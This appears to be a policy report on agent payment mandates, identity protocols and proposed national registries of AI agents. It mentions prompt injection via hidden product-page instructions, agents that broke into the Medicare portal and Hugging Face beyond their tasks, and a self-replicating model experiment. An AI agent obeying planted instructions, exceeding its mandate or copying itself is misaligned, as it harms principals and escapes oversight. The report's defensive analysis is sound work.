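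Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against replay. One of its rules still relies on the agent to comply, even though the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. Under this rule, a shopping agent must not use an open mandate for a second order unless it has received a rejection of the first. A merchant can't see whether the agent has used the same mandate elsewhere, although a credential provider could notice if every payment goes through that provider.

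*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the new version and lists 48 threats, eight of them rated high-risk in at least one of five ways to set up the protocol. Its main concern is that AP2's signatures don't protect the catalogues, search results and messages from other agents that an agent uses to choose goods before anyone signs. An instruction hidden in a product page can therefore still lead to an overpriced order with valid signatures and hashes.

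Aviv and colleagues had no complete public AP2 deployment to test, so they built their own and carried out attacks that covered all eight high-risk threats. The attacks worked on that system, but the test does not show that they would get past a payment company's fraud checks. Almost a year after Google announced AP2, outsiders still could not examine a complete working system, which suggests that adoption was limited.

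### What Visa proves to a merchant

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with a narrower problem, which is that many shops block automated visitors and can't tell a customer's shopping agent from a program that copies their prices. The protocol uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth. Visa vets an agent and lists its public key, the agent's operator signs each request, and the shop checks the signature against the listed key.

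A valid signature proves to the shop that the request comes from an agent Visa has accepted, and that the agent is there to browse or to pay. The signature applies only to that shop and page and expires within minutes, so it is hard to reuse. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise the customer or take the payment. None of this proves that the customer wanted screws or set a limit of €300, so a shop that wants such proof also needs something like an AP2 mandate.

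Visa could presumably remove an agent's key from its list, and every participating shop would then stop recognising that agent. A government could order Visa to do this, but the order would be as imprecise as blocking all requests with the operator's signature.

*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, reports that Visa launched the protocol in October 2025 with partners including Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe. It also reports that Visa's and Mastercard's systems for agents have processed real payments since December 2025. GLEIF, the foundation that manages a worldwide system of company identifiers, runs neither payment system, and a start date doesn't show how many payments agents make.

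### A mandate tied to a company's identifier

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation's (GLEIF's) Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart. A newer digital version, the verifiable LEI, can also prove that a particular person holds a particular office at a company. The working paper proposes extending this to agents through an Agent Mandate Credential.

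In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount for a set period. The credential lists the permitted kinds of transaction, the limits, the permitted counterparties and the dates. When the agent sends a payment instruction, it attaches three credentials:

- the company's verifiable LEI;
- the officer's credential, which the company's identity supports;
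- the agent's mandate, which the officer signed.

The payment provider checks the whole chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and compares the payment with the limits. It keeps the account credentials itself, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't steal them.

This design links an agent to a legally responsible company better than the others do. A public key alone identifies only whoever holds the matching private key, while anyone can look up an LEI in a public database. GLEIF argues that a universal identity standard for agents may take a long time, because agents have many changing parts, and that proof of who controls them may be enough for now. Such proof is probably enough to settle who has to pay, but an authority that wants to stop one of twelve copies still needs each copy to have its own key.

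A committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees the LEI system. It supervises the identifiers but would not approve or see individual mandates.

Much of the design is still open, and the working paper does not represent GLEIF's official position. A working group would have to define the credential's exact fields and decide whether an agent may pass its mandate to another agent. Payment providers also need a common interface for checking the credentials, and GLEIF doesn't expect the model to scale without one.

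The paper also leaves open who should check each payment against the company's rules. The candidates are the company's bank, the payment network, an identity network, a specialised start-up and the company itself. The choice matters to governments because whoever runs this check can refuse a payment. A bank already has a regulator and a duty to obey freezing orders, while a start-up may have neither. The location of the agent's signing keys also matters, because a cloud company that hosts the agent may hold them, which changes "who can be compelled or compromised".

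### Three Internet-Drafts

Three individual Internet-Drafts have explicit mandate fields. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. An individual draft carries no IETF endorsement. To become an IETF standard, it needs broad agreement among participants and formal approval, usually after a working group has adopted and revised it.

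Kroehl's Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE), the source of the furniture maker's sample record, is the most detailed standard. An optional part assigns each type of action to "allow", "hold" for a person's decision, or "forbid". A prohibition overrides any permission for the same action. An explicit ban on solvent would have given an investigator much better evidence of the furniture maker's wishes than a vague permission for "workshop supplies".

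A service that uses this part of AAE must record each decision in a form that others can recompute. Two programs given the same mandate and order must produce identical results. An investigator with the mandate and the order could therefore check whether the supplier should have refused the order, without relying on the supplier's account. But these records exclude running totals, so they can't show whether an order broke the monthly limit. Anyone who obtains a record can also read the limits and amounts in it.

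The principal, or anyone the mandate names for this purpose, can approve an action that a service has held or refused. Kroehl says that position alone does not entitle a registry or "any central supervising role" to give approval, so a regulator could approve an action only if the principal had named the regulator in the mandate. By Kroehl's own account, AAE derives from a system in production since March 2026.

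*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) prioritizes privacy. A person issues each mandate and signs it with a key that should be tied to a device. The mandate lists the permitted actions and the personal data that the agent may share. Agents use a new key for every session and then discard it. Both sides sign a receipt, but it records only the kinds of data the agent shared, so an investigator could learn that the agent shared a name, but not which name.

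Baur's sample mandate permits an agent to disclose its principal's nationality, the information Anthropic lacked in June. But the principal would typically sign this statement personally, so it would prove only that the principal claims that nationality.

A PAP mandate loses force in stages if nobody renews it. It first allows fewer actions, then at expiry only observation, and is finally suspended, after which the principal has to issue a new one. This prevents a forgotten agent, such as a purchasing agent set up by an employee who has since left the company, from keeping its authority.

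Under the draft's delegation rules, a mandate that one agent passes to another must permit the same action on the same type of object, or something narrower, and must not last longer. The rules don't compare any other conditions. If purchasing agent 1 may buy glue only in orders below €500, it could let a second agent buy glue without that limit, and the new mandate would pass. The draft also contradicts itself on whether the signature covers the mandate's current stage, so two programs that follow different passages would reject each other's signatures. A working group would probably catch such errors, which is a reason to treat individual drafts with caution.

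The third draft takes the company hierarchy as its model. Under Larsson (2026), in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, a certificate authority signs a "manifest" for each agent. The sample agent handles invoices at a Swedish company. It may read invoices, check their tax details and flag problems, but may not approve payments. It can make 1,000 requests an hour, and decisions above €10,000 need two separate approvals. An agent A below a parent P in the hierarchy inherits its restrictions by two rules:

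allowed(A, action) ⇒ allowed(P, action)

forbidden(P, action) ⇒ forbidden(A, action)

An agent therefore can't do anything its parent can't do, and everything forbidden to the parent is forbidden to the agent.

Larsson also requires monitoring for "mandate drift", the gradual expansion of an agent's behaviour beyond what its manifest permits. The system must suspend an agent that drifts, without waiting for a person if it detects two or more listed warning signs within 60 seconds. Only the principal can then let the agent resume. This could help with attacks that stay just below each separate limit, though false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

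Agents have to present their manifests, which reveal a lot about the company. The sample manifest contains a performance score, the agent's superior and lessons from its predecessor, including that a certain supplier keeps sending faulty tax data. The company would hardly want the supplier to see this. Larsson's draft was due to expire on 5 October 2026.

### Mandato and the Authority Protocol

*Mandato*, Racioppi's design based on the Italian contract of mandate, adds a log that is hard to falsify. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it:

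hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. An outside service regularly puts a signed timestamp on a summary of recent entries. If the furniture maker later deletes a solvent order, the remaining entries no longer match the timestamped summary. An auditor can check this without trusting the company. The company could still suppress an entry before the next timestamp, so Racioppi proposes more frequent timestamps or a second signer to reduce that risk.

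Racioppi has published a test plan but no results. Under the plan, the system should log every action even when testers deliberately crash parts of it. For 95% of automatically approved actions, checking the mandate should add no more than 5% to the typical time a tool takes. It is unclear how mandates from several organisations would work together, for example when one agent acts for two companies with conflicting limits.

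The Authority Protocol, from the company ChainIT, separates an agent's standing permission from its permission to make a particular payment. The standing record names the person who granted the authority, the agent, the purpose, the permitted counterparties and the limits. It also records whether the agent may delegate and what would end its authority. Nobody can pay with this record, so stealing a copy is of little use. For each payment, the system issues a short-lived credential that works once, for one exact combination of payer, payee, amount and other details. This credential is meant to counter the same replay and redirection risks that Lan and colleagues found in AP2.

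Before the agent can pay a new supplier or exceed a limit, a person has to approve that exact payment with a biometric check. Blackburn and colleagues describe the architecture in detail, but outside researchers would still need to test it as Aviv and colleagues tested AP2.

### The eight designs compared

| Design | Who issues it | What it records | Who can read it | Who can end it early | Sub-delegation | Role of public authorities |
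|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user | Goods, payment and conditions | Merchant and payment companies, each in part | No procedure in the main specification | Out of scope | None |
| Visa's protocol | Visa lists the agent; its operator signs requests | Agent, purpose of the visit, some customer details | Merchant | Visa, presumably | Not covered | None |
| Agent Mandate Credential (GLEIF) | A company officer | Actions, limits, counterparties, dates | Payment provider or other counterparty | The company | Undecided | Oversee company identifiers only |
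| AAE (Kroehl) | The principal or a trust registry | Actions, limits, dates | The service that receives it | The issuer, presumably; live checks postponed | Yes, if no broader | None |
| PAP (Baur) | A human principal | Actions, data the agent may share, expiry | Parties that verify the chain | The issuer can let it lapse | Yes, with a gap for conditions | None |
| AITLP (Larsson) | A certificate authority | Tools, data, spending, place in the hierarchy | Parties the agent deals with | The certificate authority | Yes, if no broader | None set; a council would govern the scheme |
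| Mandato (Racioppi) | The principal | Tools, limits, purpose, dates | The checking program and auditors | The principal or a supervisor | Yes, if no broader | None, but auditors can verify the log |
| Authority Protocol (Blackburn and colleagues) | An authorised person | Purpose, counterparties, limits, dates | Services that rely on it | The company | If the record allows it | None |

A company can't easily combine these designs. Kroehl's software could not read a Payment Mandate, and a payment provider that checks LEI credentials would learn nothing from a PAP receipt. Even where two designs record the same limit, they use different fields and comparison rules. GLEIF wants to explore links between its credential, AP2 and the IETF's work on agent authentication, so that they don't develop separately.

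### The official standards work

Government standards bodies started later and have not yet produced a common mandate format. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and runs it through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tested Fable 5's safeguards. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research into agent security and identity.

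The same month, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds demonstrations with commercial products, published a plan for a project on agent identity and authorisation and invited comments until April. The project would use existing standards such as OAuth to identify an agent, limit its access, show on whose behalf it acts and log what it does. Mandate records address the same problems. The project would initially focus on agents inside organisations, so it would help the furniture maker manage its own agents but be less useful to a supplier that receives an order from an agent it doesn't know. NCCoE guides are also voluntary.

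The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, launched a focus group in July 2026. ITU focus groups are open to people outside the organisation. They can't adopt standards, but they pass their reports to a study group, which may turn them into a formal recommendation. Since the ITU's members are states, governments would have a more direct say there than in the FIDO Alliance or the IETF. But the process is likely to be slower, and companies may have settled on commercial formats before it ends.

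Official guidance already influences private designs. Kroehl presents AAE as matching requirements from NIST, Singapore and the EU AI Act. This is Kroehl's own interpretation and does not mean that NIST, Singapore or the EU has approved the format.

### Why regulators get no general view

Merchants want proof that they will get paid, and principals want to limit what their agents can spend. Payment companies want evidence in case of a dispute. The commercial designs meet these needs by sending each record only to the parties to a transaction, which do not include a regulator.

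Under AP2, the agent and the merchant may hold the Checkout Mandate, and the payment companies may hold the Payment Mandate. With the receipts, these mandates can show what the user approved and what each party saw. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how an outsider could obtain them. An authority that wanted to know which agents in the country are allowed to buy solvent would have to ask every solvent supplier, and it would still miss agents that have permission but haven't used it.

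Searching by model would be even harder. AP2 ties a mandate to an agent's key, which doesn't reveal the model behind it. Racioppi's record does include the model and its version. Larsson's can list a preferred model and a fallback, so the agent may switch between them. If a government restricted one model, it could not use most of these records to find the agents that depended on that model.

Payment mandates also cover only purchases. An agent that breaks into a website or floods a public wiki with messages buys nothing, so the site's operator never sees a mandate.

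There are good reasons not to send all mandates to the state. A complete collection would show officials what every company buys, from whom and at what maximum price, and would be valuable to thieves. GLEIF wants records that can settle disputes without becoming a "surveillance artifact". Authorities can instead demand particular mandates from a merchant or payment company, much as they demand invoices today, but they first have to know which company to ask.

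## Which government registries of agents have been proposed or started?

A government that doesn't know which company to ask for a mandate could keep its own list of agents. Governments already run registers of companies, land and vehicles, and in 2026 officials and legislators in several countries proposed similar registers for agents. The proposals differ most in whether the register would show only who is behind an agent or also what the agent may do. The EU's database of high-risk AI lists products, so it shows neither.

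### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that Estonia would be the first country to give AI agents official digital identities, an idea from his advisory council on AI. Estonians use an ID card or a phone to log in to public services and banks. Someone who wants an agent to file her tax return can let it use her own login, but that login also works for everything else. The new identities were meant to let a person or company specify whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). Such an identity would have been close to a mandate record.

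Michal called it an "AI personal identification code", after the number the state gives to people. Lawyers disliked the comparison. One of them, Peeter Mõtsküla, wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". By September the government had backed away from the idea. Anni Lehari leads Aruait, a €1 million state project on agents in public services. In ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, she said agents would not get personal codes and the announcement had been a communications tactic. The person would remain responsible for whatever the agent did. Lehari also said the state had "neither an overview nor a secure way" to let AI operate within its 800 direct public services.

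In October Estonia's economy ministry circulated a bill to amend the Public Information Act and gave other institutions 12 days to comment. Under the bill, a person could register an "agent code" in a central database, which would show which agent acts for whom. At first, only private individuals could register, with one agent each. The ministry had initially planned to let companies register agents and to let one person register several, but it dropped both options, ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports.

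These cuts made the register much less useful for precise intervention. The furniture maker could not register its purchasing agents, and a person with one agent for taxes and another for phone bills could register only one of them. The limits promised in June would also depend on a technical system that nobody had designed. The responsible minister, Liina Vahtras, said, "we do not yet know exactly what the technical solution will be".

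Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent the ministry 11 pages of objections, calling the text deficient, contradictory and dangerous to adopt in that form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, explained the main technical problem in an interview, ERR's *Cybernetica arendusjuht*. Suppose a woman has a full account with the tax office and a restricted one for her agent. If both accounts accept the same ID card, the agent can log in and choose the full account, and Ansper expects that sooner or later it will. The restricted account therefore needs its own means of authentication, so somebody who ran a hundred agents with separate permissions would need the equivalent of a hundred ID cards. Each would have to be as secure as a real card, because people might otherwise give all their powers to a weaker credential, which attackers could then use instead of the card.

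Registration provides none of this, and Ansper doubted that Estonia needed a central register. He pointed to techniques that engineers are developing for the EU's digital identity wallet, an app in which people will keep official credentials. These techniques could let each organisation manage agents' permissions locally without losing security or traceability.

By the deadline, only the Government Office had approved the bill. The other ministries may not all have opposed it, since Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) reports that they preferred to stay silent until the last moment. The Competition Authority complained that nobody had assessed the economic risks and benefits of agent codes, or of offering them to e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity). *Kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?*,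 an opinion piece by Kivipuur that relays this complaint, adds that the bill lacked an assessment of its effects on data protection. The IT industry association wanted the bill to make clearer that the person remains responsible.

Vahtras replied that laws often hold up innovation, so it made sense to change the law while the technical group was still working. Nobody would have to register an agent, and no service would have to accept the codes. If the technical group found the idea too complicated or expensive, the state could drop it without losing much.

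This is a fair answer to the complaint about cost but not to Ansper's objection, because the danger he describes begins when services accept the codes. A voluntary code also gives officials little control, because if they deleted it, the agent could still use its owner's ID card and PIN.

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). Vahtras had hoped to get it to parliament by early November and change the law by the end of the year. Parliament still had to pass the bill, and the technical group had to produce a working system, before anyone could register an agent.

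### Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore is working on the technology before the law. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is testing whether the domain name system could identify agents. The system translates a name such as example.com into a server's address, and the name's owner can also publish other information under it, such as a cryptographic key. In October 2026 GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google demonstrated a design, developed with the authority, that verifies agents' identities during transactions across separate platforms. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* gives this account, based on reporting by the Straits Times.

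With such a system, the furniture maker could publish purchasing agent 1's key under its own domain, and the screw supplier could look it up before accepting an order. To withdraw the agent, the furniture maker would delete the entry, and suppliers would stop recognising the agent once their stored copies expired. No central office would have to approve anything. But the entry would show only that whoever controls the domain published it, so somebody would still have to check which company that is. An authority that wanted to stop the agent would need the furniture maker's cooperation, or would have to get the whole domain suspended, which could also take down the company's website and email.

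Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed going further with a national registry modelled on Singpass, Singapore's digital identity system. The registry would link each agent to an accountable organisation and to the activities the agent may carry out, so it would record at least an outline of the agent's mandate. The government is considering a registry but has not committed to one. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, said the authority would build on existing infrastructure and international standards, and provide its own only where industry leaves gaps.

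China has announced its first national standard for connecting agents. It has seven parts and includes a unified system for managing agents' identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which cites the South China Morning Post. If most Chinese developers adopted the same identity format, the government could create a registry much more easily later. But the standard is not itself a registry, and officials would probably need another rule to require registration.

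The United Arab Emirates already requires AI agents used by its federal government, but no others, to connect to a central "control tower" that logs their actions and reasoning. People and AI systems audit these logs continuously. The country wants to move half of its federal services and operations to AI within two years. McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, considers this a serious step and proposes adding verifiable identities, revocable mandates and an audit trail that doesn't depend on the vendor. McMullen runs a company that sells such controls and so has an interest in recommending them, but logging an agent's actions is indeed no substitute for recording what it was allowed to do.

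Russia's economy ministry has drafted a strategy under which the government would set rules for identifying an agent, its operator and the person it acts for. Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами* reports that officials would first try the rules in an experimental legal regime, and that Yandex, which could profit from them, helped draft the strategy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that a draft law in Vietnam would extend electronic identities to software and make each identity traceable to its owner or lawful manager.

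### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. The bill mainly aims to promote competition by letting users of large online platforms appoint any registered agent to act for them there. For example, an Amazon customer could shop through an independent agent instead of Amazon's Alexa. The agent would have to serve its user's interests. A platform counts as large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so the bill would not cover the screw supplier's website.

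The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would require companies that offer AI agents to register with the FTC before their agents could use a platform's interface. Users who run an agent only for themselves would also have to register. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves, and it or an approved certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. Under the draft, access depends on registering rather than on passing the evaluation, so a dishonest provider could apparently operate for almost six months before anyone checked its claims.

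The register would list providers, and the FTC would decide most of its contents. The FTC could also limit what agents may do in particular commercial settings, for example by barring shopping agents from changing a customer's password. A user's own limits, such as a maximum price, would be in a separate credential that the agent presents to the platform. NIST would have 180 days to find or write standards for four things:

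- delegation credentials with a limited scope, which the user can revoke;
- checks on an agent's identity and registration;
- revocation in real time;
- auditable records of what an agent did.

This division is sensible because the platform gets the information it needs to check an order without the FTC collecting everyone's shopping limits. The draft also restricts sub-delegation more tightly than several of the mandate standards do. An agent could pass authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent would have the same duties as the first.

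Deregistration might not stop an agent. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, says that only registered agents could access large platforms. But under the draft, a platform "may revoke or deny access" if the provider has failed to register, which leaves the choice to the platform. If a provider ignored the FTC's decision to deregister it, the FTC could take it to court, but the provider's agents would keep working on any platform that still admitted them. The draft would be stronger if it required platforms to refuse these agents.

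Deregistration is also imprecise because it applies to the whole provider. Suppose a company's agents serve 1,000,000 people, and one version, used by 20,000 of them, leaks payment details. If every platform enforced the deregistration, it would stop all the company's agents on those platforms. Its purity, the share of affected users who had the leaking version, would be 2%.

Platforms could act more narrowly by refusing a single agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", or one whose user has withdrawn consent. To refuse an agent after a first offence, a platform could rely on security standards it had filed with the FTC. It would have to give the provider its reasons, report the refusal to the FTC and allow time for a fix, provisionally 14 days, but could block the agent in the meantime. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Anthropic had no comparable procedure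 in June.

The draft would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions for their users, except for records the user tells them to delete. This exception protects an honest shopper's privacy, but a fraudster could use it to erase evidence, because the draft doesn't require a second copy for investigators.

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet verify whether an agent has served its user faithfully. An agent may favour a seller because it misread the user's wishes or because somebody designed it to, and its own explanation of its reasoning does not reliably show which. The reasoning logs in the Emirates' control tower have the same weakness.

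Goodman also questions whether the FTC should hold the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies, and Goodman thinks the registration duty may depend on more independence than the FTC now has. This worry is more serious because the draft leaves the procedure for deregistration to the FTC. Congress could reduce the risk by adding to the statute a right to notice, reasons and a hearing.

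### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House on 9 September 2026. The bill would have organisations keep lists of their own agents. NIST would write standards to help organisations find every agent on their networks, verify who built and operates it, monitor it, and allow, deny or revoke its access. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) presents the standards as guidance for organisations in general, but says federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

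The standards would call for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" and tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The furniture maker's inventory would list its three purchasing agents and any others that an employee had installed without telling anyone. The company could then cut off one agent and leave the others running.

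Such an inventory would help an authority only once the authority knows which organisation to approach. The sponsors do not describe any power for officials to order an agent stopped, which H.R. 9917 includes.

Several of the bill's supporters sell related services. One of them, Infoblox, which also took part in Singapore's tests, praised the bill for promoting methods that use the domain name system to find agents. These methods may still be sound, but NIST would need to compare them with alternatives.

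### Scholarly designs for a registry

Kolt surveyed proposals for making agents more visible, including identifiers comparable to business registrations. Blycha and colleagues object that such an identifier shows only that an agent was involved. This objection is slightly overstated, because an identifier can also lead to whoever is responsible, as a company number does and as Chan's proposal for identity binding would. But they are right that an identifier doesn't show what the agent had permission to do.

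Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc.* (2026) takes company law as its model and proposes three tiers of registration, which Blycha and colleagues summarise:

1. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
2. Standard registration records its function, the responsible deployer, the data it may access and its degree of autonomy. In return, the deployer gets some legal protection.
3. Full registration adds a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay for harm, and a machine-readable contract for settling disputes.

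The furniture maker might choose the first tier for an agent that only compares prices and the third for one that buys on credit. Werbach's incentive is attractive because it would give deployers a reason to register without threatening punishment. But if the legal protection limits what a deployer has to pay and the bond is too small, the victims bear the rest of the loss. The bond also pays only after the agent has caused damage.

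Blycha and colleagues want to stop the unauthorised act itself. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would link an agent's registration to the legal instruments that define its authority:

1. Whoever creates an agent registers it, ideally at once. A founding document records who created it, what authority they gave it and in what circumstances.
2. The registry entry links the agent to a legally responsible person or company and to the instruments that set its limits. These can be contracts with other companies as well as the owner's own rules.
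3. When the agent wants to act, software at each party compares the act with those instruments, then allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person.
4. A sub-agent gets an entry below its parent's and can't have broader authority.
5. If the responsible party revokes the agent's credential, the revocation also reaches services that hold credentials derived from it.

AULA's check resembles the one on a mandate record, but both parties' software performs it, and a registry helps the screw supplier confirm that the agent belongs to a real company. The registry wouldn't need to store the agreements.

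A government could run the registry or accredit an independent organisation to run it. Blycha and colleagues would bar AI operators and deployers from running it, so that nobody has to trust a vendor's word about its own agents. But the government would still depend on the maintainer of AULA's protocols to specify them and certify compatible software. That is currently Nooriam, the company that developed them. Much of the design is also unproven, and the paper lists a formal threat model and empirical validation among its open questions.

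### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who registers | What it records | Who can consult it | Does removal stop an agent? | Latest known step by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | Private individuals, voluntarily | Whose agent it is | Services, presumably | No | Cabinet approved the bill |
| Singapore's domain tests | Nobody has to | The agent's identity and who controls it | Parties to a transaction | Only where services check | Demonstration in October |
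| Tin's registry for Singapore | Undecided | Responsible organisation and permitted activities | Undecided | Undecided | Proposal in parliament |
| China's standard | No registry yet | Identities in a common format | Unclear | Unclear | Standard announced |
| Emirates' control tower | All federal agents | Actions and reasoning | Auditors | Unclear | Federal agents must connect |
| AI AGENT Act | Providers, including users who run their own agent | Providers; mandates in separate credentials | Platforms can check an agent's status | Only if platforms refuse it | Discussion draft |
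| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations list their own agents | Agents, builders and operators | The organisation | Only on that organisation's systems | Introduced in the House |
| Werbach's tiers | Deployers | An identifier, up to permissions and a bond | Insurers, courts and business partners | Not directly | Academic proposal |
| AULA | Whoever is responsible for an agent | Responsible party and links to the agent's mandate | Parties that deal with the agent | Where services check | Proposal |

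### What a register could reveal

A central register of mandates would reveal private information about people even if it recorded none of their transactions. If a woman authorises one agent to book appointments at a fertility clinic and another to pay a divorce lawyer, anyone who reads the two entries learns a lot about her. The register's operator could also learn how often she goes to the clinic from the clinic's queries to the register, much as an identity provider could.

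One reply is to keep the mandates out of the register. AULA's register would need only identities and some legal metadata, recorded without names, while the parties keep the contents of their agreements. Verifiable credentials go further by allowing selective disclosure, so an agent could prove to the clinic that it may book appointments without revealing that it may also pay a lawyer. McMullen argues that governments should design for selective disclosure from the start, because most decisions need one fact, not the whole file.

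The other reply is to do without a central register. A wallet on the person's phone could hold signed mandates, and a service could verify the signatures without asking the issuer. Mobile driving licences already work this way, and EU law provides for wallets that can prove that one person or company may act for another. Blycha and colleagues note that no digital identity system in force yet extends this to agents. The identity company Proof has published x401, a protocol that lets any service ask an agent to prove who authorised it, regardless of who issued the proof.

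Both replies make bulk searches harder. An authority could not search the register for every agent in the country that is allowed to buy solvent. But to stop one agent, it needs only that agent's number, the name behind it and the mandate. The best compromise is probably a register of coded identities, with a lawful procedure for opening a single entry and requesting the mandate from whoever holds it. Mandates that services check offline would also need to expire quickly.

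### A central target

Attackers could harm people by changing a central register as well as by stealing from it. If a thief added his own agent under the furniture maker's name, suppliers would trust the agent because the state vouched for it. If someone deleted thousands of entries or took the register offline, every service that refuses unregistered agents would turn away honest customers.

Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registrar, cryptographic signatures and copies stored in several places. These measures would make tampering easier to detect and outages rarer, but an attacker who took over the registrar's signing process could still create valid entries.

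Under Ansper's local approach, a break-in at one organisation would affect only the agents that organisation manages. The domain name system falls between central and local management, because each owner manages its own entries but all of them depend on a few central operators. But small companies usually have weaker security than a national registrar, so a decentralised system would probably suffer more break-ins, each with less serious consequences.

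### Costs for small users

Under Warner's draft, someone who writes a program to track her own orders on a large shopping platform becomes a provider if the program uses the interface for agents. She must register with the FTC, secure her data and keep records, and no contract can waive these duties. Some of these duties make little sense for her because she would owe them mostly to herself.

The government would also have to spend staff time on evaluations. If a million people ran their own agents and each evaluation took half an hour, the evaluations would take 500,000 hours. The FTC and the certification bodies would need about 550 full-time reviewers to finish them in 180 days.

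Self-attestation makes registering cheaper, but the evaluation is still required. Exempting people who run an agent only for themselves would be simpler, at least below some limit on spending and the number of requests. Werbach's tiers are similar in that only full registration requires a bond. A fraudster could try to stay below such a limit by splitting a large operation among many small agents, so platforms would still need to look for agents that behave alike.

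Blycha and colleagues expect registration to benefit the economy by clarifying who owns AI systems and who is liable for them. They concede that nobody has yet measured the economic effect.

### Agents that nobody registers

A register is useful when an honest company's agent goes wrong, because the company will usually want to know and can stop the agent. A fraud ring may not register or may use stolen names, so a register, like an identifier, helps against it only if services refuse unregistered agents.

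That refusal becomes more precise as more honest users register. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a shop and thieves run 100 of them, none registered. If 7,000 of the agents are registered, refusing the other 3,000 stops all the thieves' agents, but purity is only 3.3%. If 9,800 are registered, the shop refuses just 200, and purity rises to 50%. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that AULA reduces more harm as the share of registered agents grows, so they want governments to require registration before unregistered agents become common.

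This calculation assumes that the shop can recognise agents. If the thieves' agents pass for people, the shop admits them and coverage falls to zero. To prevent this, the shop would have to ask its human customers to prove they are human, which would bring back the privacy problem for people who don't use agents.

Agents that copy themselves are an even harder case. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence of how often such an agent would get past real defences. Under AULA, services that check registrations would refuse to sell computing power or data to such an agent, or to buy its work, but the agent could still run on any machine it had already broken into.

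## Would mandate records have made the interventions of 2026 more precise?

Mandate records would have made little difference in the three best-known cases of 2026. In June Anthropic needed to know its users' nationalities, which these records don't normally contain. The OpenAI agents that got into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face's systems were acting outside their tasks, so they could have had no valid mandate for what they did, but neither target checked for one. Records would help most in a more ordinary case, where a company's agent exceeds its purchasing authority and the supplier checks its mandate.

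### Five cases and six conditions

The table applies the six conditions for a precise intervention to the three real cases and two invented ones. In the first invented case, the furniture maker's purchasing agents share one login. One of them reads a hidden instruction on a website and orders €4,000 of restricted solvent from a supplier that checks mandate records. In the second, a criminal abroad downloads an open-weight model, rents a server under a false name and has an agent buy laptops with stolen card details.

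The entries are analysis, not findings by a court or an investigator. The "yes" or "no" after each failure shows whether a mandate record would have supplied what was missing. "If required" means a record would have helped only if the receiving service had refused agents without one.

| Condition | June order | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Purchasing agent | Criminal's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
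| 1. Find the agent | Met | Failed: if required | Met | Failed: yes | Failed: no |
| 2. Name who runs it | Failed: no | Failed: if required | Failed: no | Met | Failed: no |
| 3. Know what the principal authorised | Not needed | Failed: if required | Failed: no | Failed: yes | Not needed |
| 4. Lawful power over someone who can stop it | Doubtful: no | Doubtful: no | Doubtful: no | Met | Failed: no |
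| 5. A control of matching scope | Failed: no | Met, at OpenAI | Met, at OpenAI | Failed: yes | Failed: if required |
| 6. Verify the order and lift it | Met | Failed: no | Partly met: no | Failed: yes | Failed: no |

### The June order

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* correctly attributes the complete shutdown in June to gaps in identity verification. Mandate records, which state what an agent may buy or read, would not have filled those gaps. The narrower order that followed didn't need such records either, because it listed organisations.

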